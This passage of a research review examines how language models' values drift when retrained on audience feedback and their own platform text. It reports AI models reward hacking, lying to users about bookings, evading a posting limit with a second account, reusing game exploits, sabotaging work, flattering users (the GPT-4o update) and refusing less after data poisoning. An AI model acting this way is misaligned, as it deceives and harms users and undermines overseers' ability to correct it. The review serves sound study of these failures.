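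The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the smaller amounts of data, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test where half of 10,000 examples were hostile, it repeated the false claim in 16% of its answers. But in the programming test, it wrote the unsafe code in 60% of its solutions after only 200 hostile examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. Value drift probably resembles the programming case, since a model can take a harsher tone or lean towards one side of an argument without learning new facts.

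### Steering a model through its own posts

A model can also respond to its audience without retraining. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes in-context reward hacking, in which a model pursues a goal using feedback that it reads while working, and causes harm as a side effect. In the paper's example, an agent (a model that takes actions by itself) has the job of increasing engagement on Twitter. It retrieves its earlier tweets into its context and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity.

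Pan and colleagues distinguish two processes. In output refinement, a model uses feedback to improve a particular piece of work, as when the agent rewrites a tweet to do better than the last one. In policy refinement, it changes its general approach to the task. In an invented example, a platform returns an error message when an account posts too often, and an agent told to gain followers responds by opening a second account, though nobody asked it to evade the limit. A test that asks a model for one tweet would miss both processes, because the first tweet may be civil.

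No one appears to have published a rerun of the tweet experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still lists rising toxicity in pursuit of engagement among the known failures of agents but doesn't add a new test.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the closest newer experiment, reported in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They gave seven leading models a memory of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, reassurance and breathing exercises had the best past ratings, and the model offered them to a user who had been shot. Models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best past ratings over the user's or the business's real interests in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the memory. With the memory,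 GPT-5 made this choice least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often.

Shao and colleagues wrote these memories by hand to set a trap, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often real ratings would mislead a model. They saw similar results when agents built up their memories in simulated conversations. In another test, a programming agent saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary software problems. After reading its own notes, it refused 54.4% of harmful programming requests, down from 99.4%, even though no audience had rewarded it for being less careful.

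Models also tend to keep using an exploit once they have found one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three newer models, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played text games with their earlier games still in the context. They often took several games to find a way to cheat, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Two other models never cheated in this setting. *COBALT* (2026) found that recent models also adapt their programs to faulty tests. Some newer models therefore still exploit flawed measures of success, but the specific finding that optimizing for engagement increases toxicity has not been tested on them.

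That rise might not depend on engagement. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) gave models 30 of a person's tweets and had them write replies as that person. The larger models' replies were often more toxic than the tweets they were imitating. An agent that rereads its own posts could exaggerate them in the same way each round. Researchers could separate the two causes by showing one group of agents their old tweets with the engagement figures and another group the same tweets without them.

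### How far simulated audiences can be trusted

A simulation can show that training will produce a behaviour if an audience rewards it. But the experimenters mostly decided in advance how often the simulated audience would do so, so the results don't measure how often real people would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their booking tool always failed and that risky actions always turned out well for the user. They argue that the 2% result makes this less important, because a small exploitable minority is enough. That argument is reasonable for private conversations, where the model can recognize those users, but it applies less easily to a public post that everyone rates.

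El and Zou checked one result on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated win rate of 55.9%. The significance test treated every choice as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the estimate is less certain than it looks. The agreement is still encouraging for sales pitches, but it doesn't show whether real readers reward false claims. El and Zou note that real users may recognize a made-up claim and punish it.

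Predicting individuals' reactions is harder. *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, the model that played El and Zou's audience, could tell if a given user had reshared, quoted or rewritten a post. It was right between 29% and 42% of the time, depending on what information it had about the user. A random guess among the three would be right 33% of the time. This casts doubt on El and Zou's individual personas, some of which were film characters, but it doesn't invalidate their audience as a whole, because a majority vote needs only a rough idea of average taste.

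Real audience reactions are noisy. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward model trained on how often people clicked on real advertisements. It picked the more successful of two texts about 57% of the time. A language model trained on such a weak signal may change more slowly than one trained on a simulated user who always rewards the same thing.

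Whether audiences reward toxicity is also uncertain. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which covers a platform where all the users are language models, 80% of the accounts that posted toxic content got slightly more engagement on their other posts. The remaining 20% got far more engagement on their toxic posts. People may respond differently from language models, but the field experiments on Twitter and X also gave conflicting results. A model that learns separately for each audience could become hostile only with audiences that engage more with hostile posts.

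### A learned habit or a change in values

A model can learn to please one kind of user without changing how it behaves elsewhere. To tell a narrow habit from a broader change in values, researchers can look for the behaviour outside the setting where the model learned it. Williams and colleagues tested each trained model in every setting they used. The table gives the simulated users' average ratings out of 10. In every column except "Therapy, other users", training raised the ratings through harmful behaviour.

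| Trained on | Therapy, vulnerable users | Therapy, other users | Bookings | Advice on actions | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user feedback | 4.3 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Therapy, all vulnerable | 8.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable | 6.5 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Bookings | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Advice on actions | 5.7 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Politics | 4.5 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

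Training on advice about actions raised the rating for bookings from 2.9 to 7.7, and Williams and colleagues saw that model consistently lie about bookings, though it had never trained on that task. Training on vulnerable therapy users raised the rating in politics from 6.8 to 9.6. Both models seem to have learned something general, perhaps a readiness to tell users what they want to hear. The models trained on bookings or politics improved very little on other tasks, so what they learned seems more specific to the task they trained on.

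The model trained with 2% vulnerable users changed the least outside its training setting. The change still fits the definition of value drift, because the model began to encourage harm it used to discourage, and the change is in its weights. But a questionnaire without the right cue would not detect it.

El and Zou tested their models only on new examples of the tasks used in training. Their results show that the trained models write more populist campaign messages, but the models' political leanings may not have changed. Asking the models Bhatia and colleagues' 550 questions would be one way to find out whether training a model to win votes also changes the positions it takes when it isn't campaigning.

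Evidence that misbehaviour spreads beyond the rewarded task is stronger when the reward comes from automatic tests of computer code instead of an audience. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on such tests also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was less consistent. In the RL-only experiment, which used only reinforcement learning, models cheated without serious misbehaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's models had also trained on specially written documents, which may account for part of the difference.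 A social platform could likewise combine the two kinds of training, with audience reactions as rewards and the platform's text as documents.

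## Experiments that retrain models on platform text

A model retrained on platform text learns by predicting posts, and nobody has to design a reward. Its values could change because of what users write, or because the model wrote some of the text itself. Most experiments study one of these causes at a time, usually with far smaller models and datasets than a company would use.

### Short, popular posts from X

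In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues trained models on real posts from 2021 to 2023. They drew two pairs of datasets from a public collection of a million posts. In the first pair, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the second pair, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content and labeled conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait as junk. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of posts.

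The researchers continued pretraining four small models on about 1.2 million tokens of posts, then trained them on 5,000 Alpaca examples to recover their ability to follow instructions. For Llama 3 8B, they also varied the share of junk. The table gives scores out of 100 for the datasets based on engagement. The original model had the same instruction training without the added pretraining on posts.

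| Measure | Original model | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about science questions | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
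| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |

Reasoning scores fell steadily as the share of junk in the training data rose. Risk on harmful requests jumped between 20% and 50% junk and then stayed about level. Personality scores, which come from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations, changed less regularly. Half of the rise in psychopathy appeared even when the training data contained no junk.

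In the datasets sorted by content, training on the good control posts raised the risk score from 61.4 to 83.8, and training on the junk raised it to 84.4. Choosing the better posts would therefore have made the model barely safer than training it on junk. Xing and colleagues cite earlier findings that even fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training.

They also tested popularity and length separately. Compared with their own control groups, models trained on popular posts lost 16.6 points in reasoning, and models trained on short posts lost 10.0. On harmful requests, risk rose by 6.4 points with popular posts and 28.6 with short ones. Popularity, which a feed selects for, therefore harmed safety less than brevity did. Most of the wrong answers on the reasoning test were also brief, with the model skipping the reasoning and going straight to an answer.

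To repair the model trained on pure junk, the researchers increased the instruction training to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried further pretraining on ordinary web text, which helped less. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original in reasoning, 9 points below it on long texts and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests. Training on the control posts alone had made the model 4 to 7 points worse on each measure, so some of the damage isn't specific to junk. The repair data was deliberately general, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary safety training would have restored the refusals.

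### Text about how AI systems behave

People on a platform with a resident model also write about the model, joking that it has gone mad or predicting that it will turn on its owner. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI can make a model behave as the text describes. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on the same data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which showed the systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

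Each test question described a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, and the researchers held back another 1,503 to see whether the effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

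| Pretraining data | Situations in the documents | Held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new situations, unlike the small effect of text about bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues note that many of the good documents show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. A model that has never read about such choices has no example to follow, which may be why filtering out discussion of AI helped less. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, so the loss of text on other subjects may explain part of its effect.

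All four models then went through the same post-training, which included safety examples. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI was also better aligned than the one trained on ordinary data. The researchers suggest that post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent it.

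That reassurance is limited because documents about bad behaviour did have a lasting effect when the researchers added them only late in pretraining. Timing mattered less for the good documents. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2% when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of base training, and 13.2% when they were present throughout. An owner who regularly updates an existing base model with recent posts would be adding text at this late and influential stage.

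Real posts would probably have a weaker effect than these documents, which averaged about 2,800 per test question. The researchers could also train each model only once, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance.

### Model collapse and the data that prevents it

Model collapse, the gradual loss of rare material and accuracy, is the oldest worry about training a model on its own text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this loss after training each model on the output of the one before it.

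Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such studies discarded the old data in every round, while real training sets tend to grow. They trained small language models on children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and used that set to train a fresh model. When the new stories replaced the old ones, prediction error rose every round, and by the eighth, one model produced the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". Error stayed level or fell if the old stories were kept and the new ones added. With a larger set of purely synthetic stories, error still rose, but more slowly, so the original stories mattered as well as the quantity.

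In a simple linear model, this happens because each round fits some random noise and passes it on to the next. If new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount of error, so after ten rounds the error is ten times that of the first. If data accumulate, the error added by round *i* shrinks as 1/*i*², and the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error. If the dataset grows but is purely synthetic, the added error shrinks only as 1/*i*, so the total reaches 2.9 times the first round's error after ten rounds and grows without limit.

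By 2026 the question of when models collapse was largely settled. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data and avoidable with enough real data. Synthetic data can still harm models that don't collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating synthetic data alongside real data leaves a worse final model than real data alone would. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

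A platform that keeps its old posts is in the safer case, where new data is added to the old. But collapse is measured by prediction error averaged over all kinds of text, so avoiding it is weak evidence about a model's values.

### When a lean grows

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied when a model's bias grows as its outputs are added to its training data. Their example is a set of photos of women in health care who could be either nurses or doctors, with two thirds labelled as nurses. A model that makes its best guess for each photo labels all of them as nurses. If people post photos with these labels, more than two thirds of such photos in the next training set will be labelled as nurses. A model that samples its labels in proportion to the training data labels two thirds of them as nurses, so the bias stays the same.

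Suppose a model's output leans at most δ further than its training data, and each round adds *m* human examples and *k* model-written ones to a growing pool. Let *b* be the pool's extra lean compared with the original human data. The model-written examples then have an extra lean of at most *b* + δ, and the human examples have none. At that maximum, the pool stops shifting when the average extra lean of the additions, *k*(*b* + δ)/(*m* + *k*), equals *b*. This gives *b* = δ*k*/*m*, so the model's extra lean is *b* + δ = δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*. If the model writes 80% of the additions and leans up to 2 percentage points further than its training data, its lean can grow by at most 10 points.

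The experiments mostly matched this. An image classifier that exaggerated very little gained 0.8 points in 90 rounds. Another task had a large initial exaggeration. For certain activities, the training data labelled people as female in 70% of images, but the first model did so in 90%, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. For activities where most people were labelled male, the model's skew towards male grew instead.

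Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences using either sampling, which picks each word according to its probability, or beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds of retraining, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. With beam search it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was more than the bound allowed. The share of toxic completions didn't change with sampling. It fell by about 3 percentage points with beam search, because the first model was already less toxic than its training data and the loop exaggerated that difference.

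Chatbots usually sample their answers, which should help. However, post-training deliberately moves a model's answers away from the mix of opinions in its training text, as with GPT-3.5's neutrality on contested questions, so δ could be large on questions about values. Some newer training methods resemble picking the best guess, because they reward a model for agreeing with itself. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that such training can amplify existing misaligned behaviour.

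### Retraining on what users keep

The bound assumes that the model's output returns to the training data without selection, but people repost what they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses the image generator Midjourney as its example. Midjourney offers four pictures, the user enlarges one, and a public dataset collects the enlarged ones. A model trained only to imitate the pictures in that dataset still learns what users prefer, even though the dataset contains no scores or rejected pictures.

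In their theory, a user sees *K* outputs and keeps output *x* with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much users like it. For *K* = 2 this is the formula that developers use for reward models. If *K* is very large, the probability of each output after retraining is

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the current outputs)

Suppose a model writes only plain and jeering answers, and 10% are jeering. A user who sees one of each keeps the jeering one two thirds of the time, so e^r is twice as large for jeering answers as for plain ones. If every user sees two answers and keeps one, both are jeering 1% of the time, and the user has to keep a jeering one. The user sees one of each 18% of the time and keeps the jeering one in two thirds of those cases, which is another 12% of the time. If the next model is trained only on the answers users kept, 13% of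 its answers are therefore jeering. When users choose from many answers, the odds of a jeering answer double each round.

| Share of jeering answers | Choice of two | Choice of many | Choice of many, half the data fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Round 1 | 13.0% | 18.2% | 14.1% |
| Round 2 | 16.8% | 30.8% | 17.4% |
| Round 3 | 21.4% | 47.1% | 19.8% |
| Eventually | 100% | 100% | 25% |

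In the last column, half of each training set is fresh text that contains 10% jeering, as the original data did. This keeps jeering from taking over, but its share still settles at two and a half times its starting value.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that as *K*, the number of outputs to choose from, approaches infinity, *t* rounds of this process give the same model as one round of reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of weight 1/*t* for departing from the original model. The penalty therefore weakens with every round. They also prove that fresh data keeps the model within a fixed distance of the original, but only if the selected outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training data, or less than a quarter when *K* is four.

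The experiments tested the theory on small images of ten kinds of object. When selection favoured aeroplanes, the model was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds of retraining. In another test, selection favoured images that a classifier recognized with confidence. This rule did not target any kind of object, but some kinds were easier to recognize, so the mix became steadily more uneven. When two thirds of the training data was real, the mix stayed roughly even. On a platform, users might keep answers because they are witty, and if those answers also tend to favour one side in politics, the next model will too.

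A filter that removes only the account's own posts could make this worse, because it leaves in the copies that users selected. Hostile users can also exploit selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model against them.

### Copying and preference in language models

Language models show the same contrast between plain copying and selection. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models one of seven traits each, including flattery, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity and a tendency to give harmful advice. Each model then wrote text used to train the next version. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

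When each new version started from the original model and was trained only to imitate its predecessor's text, traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, a mystical, gushing tone lasted for 20 rounds without getting stronger. In the experiments on free-form documents, which come closest to platform posts, a trait grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 runs. In the experiments on chat answers, growth was sensitive to small changes in the setup. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples but faded when it had learned it from 26. When a trait did grow, the writing usually became incoherent, and in one case it degenerated into strings of lucky emojis.

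Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They always took the preferred answers from the latest version and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users liked each new version better. When each round continued from the previous version, traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, and the text often stayed coherent. The growth almost disappeared when every round started again from the original model.

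This fits the calculation based on Hardt's theory, in which a penalty tied to the previous round's model slows drift without stopping it. The continuing DPO runs used this kind of penalty. Restarting changed both the starting point and the penalty, though, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. Its design also relied on the assumption that users always prefer more of the trait, but real users may tire of it. The datasets were small, and the scores for each trait came from only 12 questions.

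### When users respond to the model

Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets those tastes change with the model, and identifies drifting preferences and a loss of diversity as the main risks. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which people whom the model serves badly ask it fewer questions, so its next training set contains less of what they wanted.

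In the main experiment, models continued American news articles, and each version trained on 5,000 continuations by the previous one. To imitate left-leaning users leaving, the researchers cut the share of left-leaning articles from 40% to 22% over three rounds. One passage in the paper gives the opposite starting mix. A classifier then judged the model's continuations of 1,000 other articles, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. The table shows the share of Llama 3.1 8B's continuations that the classifier judged right-leaning. The comparison runs used human-written continuations, with the same cut in left-leaning articles.

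| Each version starts from | Training text | Start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous version | The model's own | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| The previous version | Human | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| The base model | The model's own | 55.9% | 64.9% |
| The base model | Human | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Training a model on its own text added 11.6 points when each version started from the previous one, but only 4 points when each started from the base model. Restarting from the base model also prevented most of the growth in the experiments by Roe and colleagues.

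Wang and colleagues conclude that users' responses speed up the growth of bias when each version of a model builds on the last, but their results for Llama 2 7B make this less certain. The right-leaning share rose from 58% to 74.0% when left-leaning articles became rarer as users departed, but it rose to 74.6% when the researchers supplied new articles in constant proportions. It reached 70.6% when they reused the same articles every round. The departures therefore seem to have added little to the effect of the model's own text. The researchers also set the departures by a fixed schedule, so the experiment doesn't show whether real users would leave.

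In a preliminary test with DPO, the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3%. This doesn't contradict Roe and colleagues, because the preferred answers here were the more fluent ones. Preference training strengthens whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and that isn't necessarily the model's existing lean.

The continuations became less fluent in the main experiment, and the classifier was trained on human-written articles, so it may have misjudged some of the poorer text. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* offers some evidence that the rightward lean isn't just a symptom of collapse. GPT-2, retrained in cycles on political news, continued to shift right even when the researchers kept collapse under control.

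### Which results concern values

The experiments measure different things, and only some of them count as value drift.

| Experiment | Bears on values | Bears on quality or diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Harmful requests, personality | Reasoning, long texts |
| Tice and colleagues | Choices when the stakes are high | Small losses on general tests |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Nothing | Prediction error |
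| Taori and Hashimoto | Toxicity, gender labels | Repetition |
| Ferbach and colleagues | Only if users select for a value | Variety of images |
| Roe and colleagues | Strength of seven traits | Coherence |
| Wang and colleagues | Political lean of news text | Fluency, mathematics |

The two columns can be hard to separate because lost ability can also lower a safety score. A model that no longer reasons before answering may comply with a harmful request because it fails to recognize the harm, and its safety score would fall as it would if the model had become more willing to help. Lost ability can even look like progress, as in another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the gap between a model's scores on easy and hard mathematics problems narrowed while its overall accuracy declined.

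Tice and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that text alone can change what a model is inclined to do, since their models differed little in ability and the effect survived post-training. But their documents came from other models, and they ran only one round. Roe and colleagues most directly tested training on a model's own text, and their experiments suggest that imitation usually preserves or weakens a trait. The main exception is the political lean in news text. Selection by users more plausibly causes strong drift, but Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated it on images, and Roe and colleagues assumed the users' preference instead of measuring it.

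## Company reports on retraining from live users

Companies can retrain their models on real users' reactions, which laboratory experiments have mostly had to simulate. A few companies have published what they did and what went wrong. Their reports mainly cover the reaction channel. None involves a public feed, because the users were chatting privately with a model or writing code with its help.

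### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

In 2022 Meta put a chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to retrain the chatbot in large batches on users' conversations and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Users liked 4.0% of messages from the largest version, which had 175 billion parameters, and disliked 3.0%. To check these ratings, Meta asked paid workers to judge messages from a smaller version. The workers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. However, Meta counted a message as disliked if any one of three workers disliked it, which made the workers less likely to agree with likes and more likely to agree with dislikes.

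The workers also rated 31% of the users' own messages as poor, and 42% of the poor ones as rude or inappropriate. A chatbot that learned by imitating its users would learn from these messages too.

The report accompanied the first release, so it has no results from retraining on the public's clicks. In trials with paid workers, training a smaller Meta model on feedback raised its share of good answers from 49% to 59%. But paid workers have less reason than anonymous visitors to sabotage a chatbot.

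In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues tested ways to learn from helpful users while discounting trolls. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users. The classifier's error rate was 4% when every user labelled correctly and 31% when half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

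The researchers looked for trolls by training a model on part of the data and comparing its predictions with the labels on the rest. Removing each label that disagreed with the prediction cut the error rate to 19%. Also removing everything from users who had many such labels cut it to 12%, because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. Removing exactly the bad labels would have cut it to 8%.

The filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when trolls wrote only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. A filter like this is also a poor defence against a bias that most users share. If most people like flattery, their likes will match the model's predictions, and the filter may mistake those who object for trolls. Ju and colleagues did not study repeated retraining, and they left open whether errors would compound or correct themselves.

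### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

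In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller one that followed on 2 May.

In the second account, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory and more recent data. Each change, including the added reward based on users' clicks, had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and published no test of the update without the added reward, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of users' clicks. Clicks also weren't entirely new, since the first account describes them as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models.

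OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. Its offline tests, which run without live users, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's published principles discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it.

In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs up should do well on the click measure whether or not its answers have become more flattering, so the test was a poor check on the new reward.

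Some expert testers had noticed that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the user data were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early and publish the known limitations of each update.

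Another promise was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which might discourage answers that please people only briefly. However, in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender that planned for long-term engagement achieved it partly by changing what users wanted.

### Hearts as a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test of one user signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which they do for about one answer in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. Across ten earlier chatbots, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. None of those chatbots had been trained directly on hearts, though, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score predicts hearts once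 a model is trained to maximize it.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of answers with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. This may only mean that people who like the chatbot both give hearts and come back.

They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. A round of training took one to two days on 256 processors. Each version then answered at least a million messages from real users.

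| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 more hearts per million answers. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is 0.7% to 18.7%. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because the calculation treats messages from the same user as independent.

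The trained models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They also learned to say goodbye. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every answer, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

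Han and colleagues found these changes by reading answers and running a sentiment classifier, and note that reading doesn't scale. They report no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, although "bye" was nearly three times as common as without the heart reward. In one of their sample answers, that version replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. They also say the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

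A less visible side effect is closer to value drift. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model gave even appropriate refusals low scores. Filtering its training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. A company that used hearts without a safety reward would train its model to refuse less, even if no user had asked it to be less careful.

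Their main safeguard was to try several weights and choose a low one. They also penalized departures from the original model. They suggested, but had not yet tried, counting hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) contains the longest published record of retraining. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024, and eight more followed by March 2025, at intervals of 19 to 41 days.

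Each cycle after the launch had five steps:

1. Engineers took a filtered and varied sample of recent conversations.
2. Paid annotators compared possible answers, and their choices trained a reward model. Smaller models learned to predict users' reactions, such as whether someone would reply within ten minutes.
3. Several candidate models answered messages from the sample, and the best-scoring answers became training text.
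4. Engineers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on this text and other data, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores.
5. An A/B test compared the result with the version in use for seven days.

This was only partly a reaction channel, because the annotators provided the main reward. Users influenced the model through their conversations, the predictions that helped rank candidate answers, and the A/B tests. The third step resembles the selection that Ferbach and colleagues studied, except that reward models did most of the choosing.

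The A/B tests measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much active users did (depth). The table also shows how often the reward model scored a new version's answers higher than the previous version's, on conversations from users and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, user conversations | Preferred, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
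| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The changes in breadth for versions 8, 12 and 15, and in depth for versions 8 and 9, are within the margin of error. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but by their own figures only six did. Retraining doesn't account for all the gains, because version 9 also introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%.

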